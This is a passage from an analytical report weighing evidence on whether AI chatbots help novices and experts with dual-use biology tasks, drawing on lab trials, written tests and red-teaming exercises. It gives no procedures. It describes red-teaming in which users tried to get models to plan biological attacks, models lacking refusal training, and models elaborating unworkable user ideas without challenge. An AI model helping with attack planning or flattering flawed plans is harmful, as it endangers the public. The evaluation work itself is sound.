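Finally, the formula leaves out the chance that users reject correct advice. Suppose a novice's model is wrong only 1% of the time. If the novice rejects 5% of its correct advice and relies instead on their own judgement, which is right 70% of the time, their chance of success falls from 83% to 62%. With a model this reliable, rejecting correct advice lowers the chance of success more than missing errors does.

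### Hands-on skill

The formula's largest omission is hands-on skill. It treats a step as complete once the user has the right instruction, but following that instruction may take practice. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews with scientists who had synthesised a virus. The interviews showed that repeating the experiment was difficult and slow even for virologists who knew the system.

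Once the formula includes skill, experts gain more than novices from perfect advice. Suppose the novice carries out a correct instruction successfully 90% of the time and the expert 99% of the time. With perfect advice, the novice completes all 20 steps 12% of the time and the expert 82%. The novice's gain from the advice falls from almost 100 percentage points to 12, and the expert's from 88 to 70. The expert now gains more because of greater skill, not because of an ability to detect wrong advice.

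The result is less stark if only some steps are difficult to carry out. If four of the 20 steps require practice, a novice with perfect advice succeeds 66% of the time. Good advice may also free up time to practise. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* models work in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, and workers who hand some tasks to machines spend more time on the rest. If a novice used the time saved to raise their success rate in carrying out instructions from 90% to 95% per step, their chance of completing all 20 would rise from 12% to 36%.

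## What happened when novices used chatbots in a laboratory?

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use chatbots. Active Site, an American non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the trial, and Hong and colleagues reported it. It is the largest public trial of its kind and the best evidence on what happens when novices follow a model's advice with real equipment.

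The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone, in up to 39 sessions of four hours each. The organisers told participants what to produce but not how, so they had to find a procedure, teach themselves to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

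Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on using chatbots, which covered ways to reduce hallucinations. The group given chatbots therefore knew in general terms that a chatbot can be wrong.

### Success rates

Participants began by learning to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. Three core tasks followed: cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), cloning (joining pieces of DNA into two larger molecules) and virus production (getting cells to make a harmless virus). An additional task was to measure the amount of genetic material in a sample.

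| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 of 77 (81.8%) | 59 of 76 (77.6%) |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Cloning | 12 of 77 (15.6%) | 14 of 76 (18.4%) |
| Virus production | 14 of 77 (18.2%) | 9 of 76 (11.8%) |
| Measuring genetic material | 8 of 77 (10.4%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |

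The main result depends on nine people, and Active Site notes in its summary that one or two lucky participants can change it substantially. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers chose its size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues found that the forecasters they surveyed had also expected a clear benefit. At the actual success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

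Models seem to have helped most with cell culture. If they made no difference, a gap in success rates that large in their favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without), and one that large would arise by chance only 2.5% of the time. Participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one result near the usual threshold is not very surprising.

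Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that a novice with chatbots is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is more likely than none, and a threefold benefit is unlikely. The model lets the tasks differ but pulls their estimates towards one another. For the three core tasks together, it gives a ratio of 1.3, although the observed ratio was 0.8. If chatbots are good at some laboratory tasks and bad at others, the average is a poor guide to the tasks they are bad at.

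The group with models also got further before failing. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of that group completed each one except the final step of cloning. Undetected errors could produce this pattern, because getting part of the way requires fewer correct steps than finishing. The pattern could also arise if chatbots help with reading and planning but do little for the hardest manual work.

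The same people tended to succeed at several tasks. Everyone who produced virus had already passed cell culture, because the organisers required it. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have completed all three core tasks, but four did in one group and five in the other. Some participants were evidently more able or more persistent than others. Multiplying average success rates, as in the 20-step example, would therefore understate how many novices finish.

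### Signs of bad advice

In the chat transcripts, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For cloning, the models had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific pieces and materials, and Hong and colleagues report that the models frequently got these wrong. People with models sent in their first request for materials sooner than the internet group did, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

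Participants who used the models more had somewhat higher odds of success, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish this from no effect. The lack of a clear benefit is only weak evidence that the models gave bad advice. Too few people succeeded at the later tasks to include them, so the comparison covered only cell culture, where the models' instructions were mostly usable. People who are stuck may also ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

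If experience helps people use a model well, participants with more biology experience should have gained more on the cell-culture task from using the models. They seem to have gained slightly less, though the estimate is again very uncertain. Everyone in the trial was a novice, so the comparison can't show how a trained scientist would have done.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see the models as less helpful, while participants without models grew more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the researchers attribute the shift to the models' limits rather than the difficulty of the tasks. Novices can apparently learn from experience that a chatbot is less useful than they had hoped, but losing confidence in it overall doesn't enable them to identify which answers are wrong.

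In the exit survey, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues think watching someone perform a technique may teach hands-on skills better than text does. On this reading, participants lacked skill more than they lacked correct information. The survey is not decisive, though, because the group with chatbot access had chatbots from three companies and may have split its votes among them. That group also used chatbots more than any single website.

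Poor use of the models is another possible explanation. In a commentary for METR (2026), the trial's co-author Luca Righetti points out that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. Two in five participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph may help a model diagnose a problem with an experiment. Righetti also asks how researchers could search hundreds of pages of records for places where the models gave wrong advice.

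### A recount from participants' notebooks

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of the records of participants who had access to models. The analysis begins with the first part of the cloning task, which requires no laboratory skill. Participants had 17 pieces of DNA and had to work out from the sequences which pieces would join to make the two required products, and by which method.

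The researchers chose this step because all the later work depended on it and because the participants had recorded what they did in their notebooks. They also expected that a model would get the step right if it had enough information.

The original analysis suggested that laboratory skill was the main obstacle. Sixty of the 77 people with models requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people then made both products, so the other 44 seemed to have chosen correctly and failed in the laboratory. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked which pieces each person used in their last attempt.

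| How far people with models got in the cloning task | People | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 22% |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 | 35% |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 | 5% |
| Used the right pieces and method but failed | 17 | 22% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 16% |

On this count, 33 people used the right pieces, and 29 of them also used the right method. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56 people in the original count. Of the 65 people who failed, 31 were following a plan that could not have worked, however good their technique.

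The 27 people with the wrong pieces were still using them in their last attempt, even though participants could send in several samples a day for sequencing and get the results within 24 hours. A bad result would show that the product was wrong, but not necessarily whether the plan or the technique was at fault.

### Did wrong advice cause the failures?

The notebooks record what people did but not why. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the transcripts that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that the 2025 models handled poor prompts less well than 2026 models do. Some of the 27 may therefore have asked a good question and followed a wrong answer, while others may have left out information that the model needed. An expert might have avoided both problems, but only the first is a failure to detect wrong advice.

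Counting only the last attempt could mislead in either direction. Someone may have started with the right pieces, failed through poor technique and then switched to the wrong ones. That person would count as having failed because of the plan, though technique was the original problem. Someone else may have followed bad advice for six weeks, then found the right plan with too little time left to practise. That person would count as having failed in the laboratory, though bad advice had used up most of their time.

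The 41% figure is also a doubtful guide to how the other participants would have done. Those who worked out the right plan were probably more careful or more able, and so more likely to succeed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that no one can know whether people with the wrong plan would have failed anyway, and say only that the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%. With only 29 people, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 26% to 59%.

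A rough estimate of how much the faulty plans mattered can be made by assuming that all 31 people who had one received a correct plan instead. If 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task, or 32%. If they had succeeded half as often, the figure would be 24%, and if all of them had failed for other reasons, it would have stayed at 16%. The internet group's rate was 18%, so the effect of the faulty plans could have been anything from nothing to cancelling out a large benefit from the chatbots.

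The internet group, which had no chatbot to mislead it, did only slightly better at cloning, with 14 successes against 12 in the chatbot group. If wrong advice from the models had ruined many attempts that would otherwise have worked, the gap should have been much larger. Those in the internet group who failed either made similar mistakes by themselves or failed for some other reason.

The recount's figures cover only the people with models, so they can't show whether the internet group made similar mistakes. In the original trial, the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, which suggests that they did. But the trial counted a request as correct even when it included wrong pieces, which is the flaw the recount exposed. Checking the internet group's notebooks in the same way would be a much better test.

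The results offer one small hint that the groups differed. Twenty-two people with models and 18 without made at least one acceptable product. Of these, 12 with models (55%) and 14 without (78%) went on to make both with no errors. Perhaps the models helped people get one product roughly right but left mistakes that stopped them from finishing. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

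Wrong advice can reduce uplift without leaving novices worse off than they would be with the internet alone. If novices would have picked the wrong pieces anyway, a chatbot that recommends wrong pieces neither helps nor harms them. The evidence from cloning fits this lost benefit better than it fits active harm. Lost benefit also disappears more easily, since a model that gave the right answer would help at once, even if the novice couldn't check it.

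### Wrong advice or missing skill?

Some people took the trial's result as confirmation that a lack of tacit knowledge keeps novices from succeeding, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. Rodriguez and colleagues lean towards the second view, and argue that model mistakes may explain part of the low uplift that others had attributed to a lack of hands-on skill.

A person can choose pieces of DNA at a desk with the information provided and explain the choice in writing, so this is not tacit knowledge in any ordinary sense. The people who failed at this step may also have lacked laboratory skill, but that was not what stopped them. In the group with models, faulty plans ended 31 cloning attempts, while laboratory failures ended 17 that had a sound plan.

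Jia and colleagues made a broader case against relying on tacit knowledge in October 2026, a week before the recount appeared. They separate know-how that people could write down but usually don't from muscle memory and from knowledge spread across a team. A chatbot might supply the first kind in words, but it could supply the other two less easily. They argue that muscle memory is easier to acquire than sceptics suppose. About 131,500 people received biology degrees in the United States in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year compete to engineer biological systems in the iGEM contest.

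Those figures show that laboratory skills are common. They are weaker evidence that someone can learn those skills alone, because most of these students have teachers and a working laboratory. The paper also mentions teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home, which is closer to working alone but is a simpler task than making a virus.

The cell-culture results support them more directly. Scientists usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells by eye from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed the task without a mentor or a chatbot, a higher rate than the researchers had expected. So a determined beginner with equipment, videos and several weeks to practise can learn some tacit skills.

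The virus production results give the sceptics more support. The organisers supplied the DNA for this task, so mistakes in cloning could not carry over into it. Only 14 of the 53 people with models who had passed cell culture produced enough virus, compared with 9 of 42 in the internet group. Even if everyone with models had succeeded at cloning, at most those 14, or 18% of the group, could have completed all three core tasks. Faulty plans for cloning could therefore explain a large part of the low completion rate, but far from all of it.

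That doesn't show that a lack of skill explains the rest, since bad advice could also have misled participants about a key material for virus production. Many also ran short of time. In the 57-day trial, half of the group with models took a month or more to pass cell culture, and half of the internet group took at least 45 days. With a longer trial, both groups might have done better at virus production even if the models' advice had stayed the same.

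The 17 people who failed at cloning despite a sound plan are just as hard to classify. They may have had poor technique or correctly followed a wrong instruction from the model. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the choice of pieces and method because it has a definite right answer. Advice on bench work is harder to grade, and a notebook may not record how well someone did the work.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objections concern harder work than anything in the trial, such as adapting a weapons procedure to a new site. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified the cloning and tested the tasks separately. They caution that their results can't show whether a participant could complete the whole process independently. A novice who succeeded at every task in the trial would still face the problems she describes, so the recount doesn't refute her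 argument. But the trial gives little support to the claim that lack of skill alone held novices back.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The experiment was based on the view that skill is often the main barrier for untrained people. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Each person had two attempts at a common three-day procedure to make harmless bacteria produce a protein.

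On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. By the end of the second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished.

Laboratory tests then confirmed the protein in samples from only three people in the group with the model and two in the internet group. One person in each group had passed the checks on all three days without making a detectable product. The daily checks mostly showed whether the bacteria were growing, which they can do without making the protein. A novice working alone would have had good reason to think the procedure had worked.

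The success rates overstate what the volunteers could have done alone. When someone was stuck, an expert helped, for example with writing another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. Romero-Severson and colleagues also concluded that the task was too easy to separate the two groups well. If most people can finish without a model, a model can't help much.

In an earlier version of the study, volunteers talked to a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear. It frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Anyone could notice this error by looking at the machine, but the instructions still caused substantial confusion because the volunteers did not know what to do instead.

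Switching to o1 seemed to solve the equipment problem. Users then complained that the answers were too long and detailed, and that reading them slowed the work. Longer answers also give a novice more to check.

### Plans for further trials

Active Site has committed to repeating and refining its trial as models and users improve, but as of early December 2026 it had published no follow-up results. Its existing results cover the models of mid-2025, and the selection changed during the trial when participants gained access to GPT-5 in August.

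In the commentary for METR, Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million, comparable to a major biology benchmark. Finding people to run a trial is harder than paying for it, because the first took a team of four more than a year.

A larger repeat would give a better estimate of uplift, but it wouldn't by itself show how much of the shortfall came from wrong advice. Researchers could test that by giving a random half of the participants a correct plan for the cloning task and having the rest work one out with the model. If the people with the plan did much better, bad planning advice would explain much of the shortfall, but if they did no better, the main obstacle would be the laboratory work. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend recording the number and type of mistakes at every stage, which would also help show which errors people notice and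 which they correct.

Neither laboratory study included experts. Active Site suggests extending its method to PhD students, and *Active Site*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists expert uplift among the subjects the group is considering. Righetti expects such studies to be substantially harder. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

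## On written biology tasks, do experts gain more from AI than novices?

Written tests are much cheaper than laboratory trials, and researchers have given them to both novices and experts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which Scale AI and SecureBio published in February 2026, novices who could use chatbots beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. This study provides the strongest evidence against the idea that wrong advice limits what novices can do.

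### Novices with chatbots against experts without them

The researchers counted people as novices if they had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds such as English, philosophy or political science. Over two months they worked through sets of short questions, using chatbots for one task and only the internet for the next, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without chatbots. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Most did a single longer task on a computer, with or without chatbots. People with chatbots could consult several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

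Novices' adjusted accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly 3.4 times as high. This is a large gain, although by this measure novices with models still got more than four-fifths of their answers wrong. The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups and is higher than the ratio of their accuracies.

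On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical troubleshooting in virology, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, the novices' score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. On a molecular biology test, experts still scored higher than novices with models, by 32.5% to 25.3%. Scores are low partly because each question lists four to ten statements, and a person must pick out all the true ones to get any credit. Someone who judged 90% of statements correctly would get a ten-statement question right only 35% of the time, if their errors were independent.

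The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Scale AI recorded the novices' progress every 30 minutes and found that the advantage from models often grew as people spent longer on a task. Some of the novices' lead over the experts may therefore come from extra time. Some of the novices had also tested language models or written prompts before, so they probably got more out of the models than most beginners would.

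A bigger limitation is that the experts had no chatbot, so the study did not measure how much the same model would have helped them. It shows only that a novice with a model can outscore an expert without one. To gain as many percentage points as the novices did, experts with models would have had to score about 45% on the virology test and 62% on the pathogen test. On its own, the average model scored 41% on the pathogen test, so the experts would have had to improve greatly on its answers.

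Models gave no clear benefit on one long task, an expert-level design problem in virology. Novices scored 58% with the internet alone and 53% with models. The researchers had given everyone the key paper, and they suspect this made the task more about reading than finding information. They also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, so the result may not mean much. If their explanation is right, a model helps novices less when they already have a reliable source.

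### Why did models do better alone?

On most of the tests, the best model working alone beat the novices who were using models. It scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, compared with 25.3% for the novices. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, it scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%. The researchers gave the models each question with no follow-up, whereas the novices could question several models at length.

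Accepting wrong answers cannot by itself produce this gap, because a novice who copied everything a model wrote would get the same score as the model. Novices who score lower than the model they are using must have either rejected some of its right answers or never obtained them.

Novices can miss a right answer without rejecting it. They may leave out a detail that the model needs, or use a weaker model. The gap is widest when novices are compared with the model that turned out to be best on each test, which they could not have identified at the time. On the pathogen test, novices scored 41.3% and the average model scored 41.1%, as one would expect if people chose a model more or less at random and believed it. Refusals probably explain little, because about 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards.

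The detection rate can't be inferred from the gap either. A novice using the best model on the molecular biology test would score 25% by keeping half of the model's right answers and correcting none of its errors. A novice who kept 40% of the right answers and corrected 11% of the errors would get the same score. Telling these cases apart would require comparing each of the model's answers with the one the novice submitted.

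The researchers analysed what participants wrote, mostly with the help of other AI models. About 83% of the participants who had access to models tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. People who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that novices lost more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. This is only a correlation, though, and people who deferred more may also have asked better questions.

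Novices were badly overconfident with or without models, though models improved their calibration. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those with only the internet.

Novices beat the best model on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, by 27.8% to 21.1%. The researchers suggest that people add more when questions are open-ended. But a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for this test early. The result is therefore weak evidence that novices can improve on a model's answers.

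### OpenAI's comparison of experts and students

An older trial, published by OpenAI in early 2024, tested 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. All participants wrote answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, which graders marked out of ten. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students.

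Experts gained more on both measures, as the strong form of the argument predicts, but none of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of outcomes it tested. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected that the correction was too strict for such a small sample and that the results were more worrying than OpenAI suggested. Some correction of this kind is normal, but Marcus was right that a non-significant result from groups of about 25 people does not show that a model gives no help.

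Experts gained 0.63 points more in accuracy from GPT-4 than students did, but the margin of error on that difference is about 1.4 times as wide as on either group's gain. Experts also had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while students had the standard version, so refusals could explain part of the difference.

GPT-4 is also nearly four years old, so the trial is a poor guide to the size of either gain today. It is of historical interest because few trials have tried to compare the two groups' gains.

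### Who catches the errors?

More recent evidence comes from system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that AI companies publish with their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes an exercise, known as red-teaming, in which Anthropic asked experts and non-experts to try to use the model to plan chemical or biological attacks. People who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while those who did not tended to carry the errors forward. This observation closely matches premise 3.

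Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, figures that turned out to be guesses, and exaggerated claims about what a design could achieve. The model's initial plans were optimistic, and its responses dismissed practical obstacles. It readily revised the plan when challenged.

This behaviour gives experts an advantage beyond noticing mistakes, because they know what to challenge. The model could often produce a better plan, but only for a user who objected to the right things. A novice could object to everything, but a model that changes its answers easily when challenged may also abandon correct advice.

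Anthropic gives no counts, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate for either group. It also cautions that the problem may be worse in the red-teaming version, which lacked the usual safety training. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that most of Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons depends on the judgement of people who took part in exercises like these. Individual judgements can differ widely. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third gave it zero, the score for nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

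Anthropic also gave a similar exercise to its STEM fellows, who reported that the model challenged weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad ones. Such error-checking by the model should help less knowledgeable users most. Even so, reviewers judged the fellows' plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in procedure and practical planning, while they judged the experts' plans largely feasible. The fellows also said they had to rely on their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers.

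Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, partly because of "a tendency to make mistakes that require significant expertise to catch". It also cited the model's poor strategic judgement and weak new ideas. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that this model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risks and had not improved on several of its weaknesses.

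### Generalists nearly match specialists

Another exercise with Mythos 5.1 suggests that people may not need much specialist knowledge to use a model well. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group paired each of five biologists with an expert in using language models. All five biologists had doctorates, but only two specialised in plant disease. The other three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease.

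The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. It thought specialists kept a modest advantage because they could spot small technical points and suggest alternatives. For example, they noticed a trade-off, missing from the model's output, between different ways of making the crop resistant.

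This weakens the claim that only someone trained in the exact task can get much from a model. It is less informative about novices, since every team paired a PhD biologist with someone skilled at getting good results from AI. With only five teams, one unusually good team could also change the result.

Average scores may also understate how much the specialists' corrections mattered. A grader may take off only a few marks for an error that would cause a critical failure in practice. Researchers need to count such errors separately to see how often that happens.

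### A doctorate in a related field is not enough

Anthropic ran a trial with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it shared with selected partners in April 2026 but did not release to the public. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes how biologists with doctorates, but no background in biological weapons or biodefence, had 16 hours of working time to write a complete procedure for producing a virus that is difficult to make. Scientists had already published a way of making the virus. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible critical failures.

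The table gives the average number of critical failures that remained. The last column is a rough estimate of how often a procedure would contain none, assuming each of the 18 failures is equally likely and independent of the others.

| Who wrote the procedure | Procedures | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Implied chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
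| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 | 1.1% |

Participants with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete procedure. The best attempt with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and all but two of the participants had at least four. By the calculation in the table, going from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview multiplies the chance of a faultless procedure by about 27 but still leaves it below 1%. Anthropic had decided in advance to consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable, which would imply about a 15% chance of a faultless procedure.

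Smaller differences in the table may be noise. People using Opus 4.6 made more fatal errors than people using the older Opus 4.5, but each group had only ten people. The Opus 4.5 group also had four days to use their 16 hours, while the other groups had three.

On average, the biologists did no better than the model alone. If they had started from work like the model's own, corrected a third of its critical failures and added none, they would have averaged about 2.7. They may have missed nearly all the errors, or caught some but introduced others. They may also have received worse advice than the model produces when it works alone with more tools. The grading covers only the errors that remained, so it doesn't measure how many the biologists noticed.

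These biologists were not experts in the task itself, and their results suggest that a degree in a neighbouring field is not enough to make a model's advice safe to rely on. The results don't show how much better a specialist would have done, because no specialists wrote procedures under the same conditions. In a real attempt, someone might also discover some of a written procedure's mistakes in the laboratory, although Anthropic notes that even a procedure with a perfect score would be difficult to carry out.

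In a second trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they found technical gaps even in the best ones. In some cases, the user proposed an unworkable idea and the model elaborated on it without questioning the premise. Like sycophancy, this failure starts with a mistake by the user, so experts are less exposed to it.

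Anthropic contrasts these results with those of its expert red-teamers, who consistently constructed largely feasible plans. It concludes that the model multiplies abilities people already have. The contrast is partly misleading as a measure of uplift because, as Anthropic acknowledges, experts can reach credible plans without a model. When Anthropic asked experts how much the model had added, the median answer was two on a scale from zero to four, which means it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Only two biology experts gave it a three, and nobody gave it a four.

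### Where help seems greatest

Several red-teamers who tested Mythos Preview independently came to think that the model helps most where the user knows least. If so, novices should gain more than experts. One expert cautioned that this impression might partly reflect how hard it is to recognise errors outside one's own field.

Users' own accounts cannot show which explanation is right, because someone new to a subject may feel greatly helped whether the model's advice is excellent or plausible nonsense. Ratings of helpfulness are therefore least reliable for novices, whose uplift is most in dispute. The same problem affects the crop-protection exercise, where seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. They may have been right that they could not have written such a plan alone, but the plan could still have been unsound.

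An independent grader who has the right answers can tell whether AI really helped or only seemed to. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices' scores against the tests' own answers rose several-fold, so much of the help was real, at least for questions with definite answers. In Anthropic's trials, which asked for complete plans, specialist graders found serious gaps that the people who wrote the plans had missed. The red-teamer's caution seems to matter more for long, open-ended work than for single questions.

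The caution also applies to experts. A weapons project would draw on several specialities, and nobody is trained in all of them. Experts who say that a model helps them fill gaps in neighbouring fields are using it on subjects where they are closer to novices, and their ability to catch errors in their own speciality may not carry over. They may still be better than novices at knowing when to ask a colleague or which claims to test.

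### Do experts benefit first?

Some critics of novice trials argue that these trials give warning too late, because experts can benefit from a model that would still mislead a novice. In their view, by the time novices succeed in a trial, people with partial expertise may have been using similar models for years to get past the steps that held them back.

Two past cases give the argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons and killed people with a nerve agent, had science graduates among its members. American investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

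Anthropic's assessments also support this view. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, although it did not think the model had crossed its threshold for novel weapons. Unlike a beginner working alone, a well-resourced group could hire people to check the model's advice.

The results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are more mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of exercises on two subjects, bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated report. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed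 without the model.

The experts' report may have ranked first because experts use models better, or because they would have written a better report anyway. No report so far has scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, so even the experts did not overcome the model's weaknesses. Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that is only superficially relevant and treating minor variations on existing work as new. The gain in speed is clearer than any gain in feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably does not cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but doubts that such exercises will reveal in advance when a model does.

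Experts have plenty of room to improve on these written tests, having scored only about 22% on the virology test. This weakens the usual objection to the claim that experts benefit more, which is that they have less left to gain. How much they gain depends mainly on how good the model is and whether they can improve on its answers.

Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on that test working alone, according to Anthropic. A novice who would otherwise score 5% could copy its answers and gain 53 percentage points, while an expert who did the same would gain 36. To gain as much as the novice, the expert would have to score 75%, which would mean correcting about 40% of the model's wrong answers while keeping all its right ones. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different versions of the test, but it shows how hard it is for experts to gain more than novices once a model scores well above them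 both.

On long, open-ended tasks, experts may continue to gain more than novices for longer. A user who copied Mythos Preview's whole procedure would have copied about four fatal errors, and one who could not find them would have gained very little in practice. An expert who could find them would have gained a nearly finished procedure. Its value would depend on what the expert could have written alone. An expert who already knew the published method would have saved some time, while one who was stuck at a particular step might have gained a great deal.

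Experts can therefore benefit first even if novices eventually gain more. In the 20-step example, the novice's gain in percentage points overtook the expert's only once the model made almost no errors. On written tests of single questions, novices probably already gain more than experts, because copying one answer doesn't require a long chain of correct steps. Evidence from complete procedures suggests that novices were not yet gaining more on those by the spring of 2026.

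Even if each expert gains more, novices may matter more in total because there are so many of them. If one American in a million wanted to kill on a massive scale, and 200,000 Americans had doctorates in biology, there would be about 340 people with that motive, but on average only 0.2 of them would be biologists with doctorates. Those biologists would add as much risk as all the others combined only if a model raised each biologist's chance of success by about 1,700 times as many percentage points as it raised each other person's. This assumes that training and motive are unrelated, and that all the others would make a serious attempt. The past cases of trained attackers give reason to doubt both assumptions.

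Researchers could test the strong form directly by having each novice and expert complete two matched tasks, one with the internet alone and one with the model as well. Half would start with the model, in case practice on the first task helped with the second. Comparing each person's two results would avoid much of the difficulty of finding comparable experts, whose experience can differ by decades. If the researchers also planted known errors in the model's advice and recorded which ones people corrected, they could measure how much of any difference in gains between novices and experts came from detecting errors.

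## What happens in other fields when people act on wrong AI advice?

The biology trials did not plant known errors in a model's advice and count how many each group corrected, but radiology experiments have come much closer to that design. Studies of medicine, business and software also show what happens when people act on advice they can't easily judge.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

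In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which helped build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The last column of the table is a rough calculation of each group's overall score on those 40 mammograms. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%.

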